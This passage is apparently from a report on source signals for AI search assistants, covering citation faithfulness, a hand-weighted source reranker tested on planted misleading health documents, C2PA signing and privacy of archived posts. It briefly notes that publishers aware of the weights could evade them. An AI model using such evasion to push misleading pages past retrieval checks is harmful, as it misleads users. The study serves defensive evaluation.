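Even a complete citation can't show that the model took its answer from the cited page. Researchers usually test whether the page supports the claim, but *Cited but Unused* (2026) argues that this test is uninformative about where the answer came from. The paper cites van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found that one model with 8 billion parameters chose its citations by shallow cues, in a process separate from writing the answer. Another test is to remove the page and measure how much the model's preference for the answer changes, but the paper argues that this only weakly distinguishes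 answers that came from the page from those that didn't. For a user checking a claim, it matters more that the page supports the claim and is current than that the model used it.

### Tests of ranking by source

A search system can also use a page's origin before the assistant answers. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source. They chose the weights by hand:

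| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

They tested this with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%. The misleading share fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

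The misleading documents were all accurately labeled as user-generated or AI-generated, which should have made the test easy for this method. When the researchers gave misleading documents more reputable labels, the method had more trouble keeping them out. The researchers note that someone who knew about the weights could avoid the penalty entirely.

The gain in relevance is harder to interpret. The researchers defined relevance by topic, so a document's source should not have affected it. The reputable documents in this small collection may have matched the queries' topics more often. The study used only ten queries, and the researchers call its results exploratory.

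With these weights, ResFrac's repost of the joke about eating rocks would probably have scored 0.70 as an organisation's report, while a geologist's blog post explaining the joke would have scored 0.50.

*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach that considers both the page and the question. The system can let a page through, add context to it, exclude it or send it for review. For example, a manufacturer may give accurate specifications for its own product but have an interest in making it compare well with rivals. Adding context seems best for many such pages, because the assistant can use the specifications and tell the user who supplied them. The study did not test whether this produces better answers.

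### Small publishers and unsigned pages

Provenance signals take money or technical skill to supply, so a search engine that rewarded them could favour large publishers. C2PA replies that its standard is open and royalty-free, and that organisations of any size can use it. But a small newspaper would still have to pay for a certificate and fit signing into its publishing software. Basic dates are much cheaper to supply, because most website software generates a sitemap automatically, according to Google, and archives copy pages without charging the publisher.

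An assistant can avoid much of this bias by using signals to resolve specific doubts instead of favoring pages that have them. If a fan site reports Berg's appointment and the club confirms it, the fan site's lack of a signature no longer matters.

Honest pages often lack these signals, and IPTC and C2PA disagree somewhat about what their absence means. IPTC hopes that one day "the absence of C2PA metadata will be signal enough" to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", but says it does not want a two-tier system and that nobody should judge an item purely by whether it has credentials.

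A missing signature is stronger evidence that a page is false when more true pages are signed. Suppose that 10% of pages are false and that none of the false pages are signed. If 2% of true pages are signed, a missing signature raises the chance that a page is false from 10% to only 10.2%. If 95% of true pages are signed, it raises the chance to 69%. These figures are invented, but signed text is rare today, so the first case is much closer to the present. Pages from before the standard existed are also unlikely ever to be signed, so penalizing unsigned pages would in effect penalize pages for their age.

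The weights used by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon have a similar flaw. A page of unknown origin gets a weight of 0.35, less than the 0.40 given to a forum comment. In their test, that rule could rank an honest but unlabelled page below a misleading post with a correct label.

A signature also cannot show that a statement is true. According to C2PA, a valid credential means only that the record is well formed, nobody has tampered with it, and the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Radio France could have signed the comic segment that Gemini treated as news, and the signature would have been valid. Knowing the origin still helps a reader who knows something about the source. If the advice to eat rocks had carried a signature from The Onion, a reader who knew that The Onion publishes satire could have recognized it as a joke.

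### Archived copies of deleted posts

Archiving can conflict with people's wish to delete what they wrote. Someone may delete a post because it was wrong, revealed an illness or attracted threats. An assistant that links to an archived copy makes the post easy to find again. Memento could add to this problem, because Van de Sompel and colleagues allow for servers that protect a page's current version while leaving its earlier versions open.

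Credentials also raise privacy questions, which World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines. The core standard does not identify the person who made a file, but extensions can. C2PA gives the example of someone who films police violence and sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which removes information about that person before using it. A rule requiring named authors would penalise such footage, even though leaving out the name protects the person who filmed it.

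Assistants could treat institutions and private individuals differently. A government department or a newspaper has a weak claim to keep its past statements from the public, so linking to archived copies of its pages is usually reasonable. For a private person's post, the assistant could store only the date and a hash of the text. It could then check whether the live post had changed without keeping a copy of the contents.

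If the author then deleted the post, users could no longer check the claim, which is a good reason not to base important advice on a single post.
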